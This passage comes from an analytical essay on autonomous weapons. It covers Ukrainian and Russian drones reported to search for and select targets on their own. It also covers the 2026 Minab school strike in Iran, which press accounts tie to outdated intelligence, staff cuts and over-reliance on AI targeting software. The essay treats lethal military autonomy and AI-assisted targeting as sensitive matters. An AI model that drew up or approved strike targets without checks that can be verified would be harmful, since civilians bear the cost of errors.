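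There are also reports of drones that search for targets. In October 2023 *New Scientist* reported that a Ukrainian drone, the Saker Scout, could recognise 64 types of Russian military object and had carried out attacks by itself on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own. If the two sides used them this way, both drones were autonomous weapons in the full sense.

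The number 64 is a rare published detail about a list of target types, but readers cannot tell from it what the list contained. Neither report specifies the operating area, the time window or the number of strikes allowed. Both also come from interested parties, since the manufacturer described the Saker Scout and Ukraine described the V2U, a Russian drone.

Human control was still common in late 2026, for instance in Ukraine's autumn offensive with ground robots. Developers now speak of "autonomy from launch", in which drones would coordinate and choose among actions that a commander has authorised, while people monitor them when the communications link allows. The commander's limits would then matter much more than they do for a drone that locks on to a target at the last moment.

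An investigator cannot tell from a burnt-out truck whether a pilot or a computer chose it. Most published videos come from the side that launched the drone, so failures are less likely to appear, as with the films of soldiers surrendering to drones. An investigator would need the drone's settings, its stored images and evidence from the ground about who was in the truck. Until armed forces share that information, observers can establish from the war that drones can find targets after jamming, but not how often those targets are lawful.

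### A target that people approved in Minab

People can also approve targets based on outdated information. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Early figures were higher, with at least 175 dead according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

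The weapon was reportedly a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that flies to a place people have chosen, so this was not an autonomous strike. Its planners had specified the point of impact, which is a tighter limit on area than any geofence. According to NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026), the images suggest that the strike on the school was part of a precision attack on the adjacent military complex.

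The mistake seems to have occurred well before launch. Officers at US Central Command prepared the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a *New York Times* account relayed by Middle East Eye. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the software for preparing targets contained alerts for this purpose. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the intelligence was years out of date.

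A better check was probably feasible. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the school had been easy to identify online for years. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the reported findings showed a violation of the laws of war rather than a blameless mistake.

How much AI contributed to the strike on the Iranian school is less certain. Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and that they thought it was ordinary human error. By September, Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's review, had attributed the strike to old intelligence and satellite imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to Erfan (2026) in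 *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (International Business Times UK, 2026) adds that the cuts affected staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

The two explanations can both be true. Software can quickly draw up a target list from a database with an old entry that a person failed to correct, and the faster it does so, the less time people have to notice the mistake.

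The official findings remain secret. Lawmakers say that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would not publish it before the elections of 3 November. The Pentagon had not published it by 26 November, O'Connor reports. President Trump said in the summer that he did not think the United States was responsible. AP (2026) noted that the number of munitions was still unknown. The press accounts agree that the intelligence was outdated, but they rely heavily on anonymous officials.

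The Minab case weakens the assumption that a human decision about a specific target is always better informed than limits set for an autonomous weapon. A person approved this target using information that was apparently older than any time window discussed for a loitering munition. But the case does not favour autonomous weapons either, because their users would rely on the same kind of database to draw the operating area and mark schools as off limits. If the database still listed the school as part of a military site, a geofence based on it would put the school inside the permitted area.

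Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Autonomous weapons need this check because their own records do not show whether a target was lawful.
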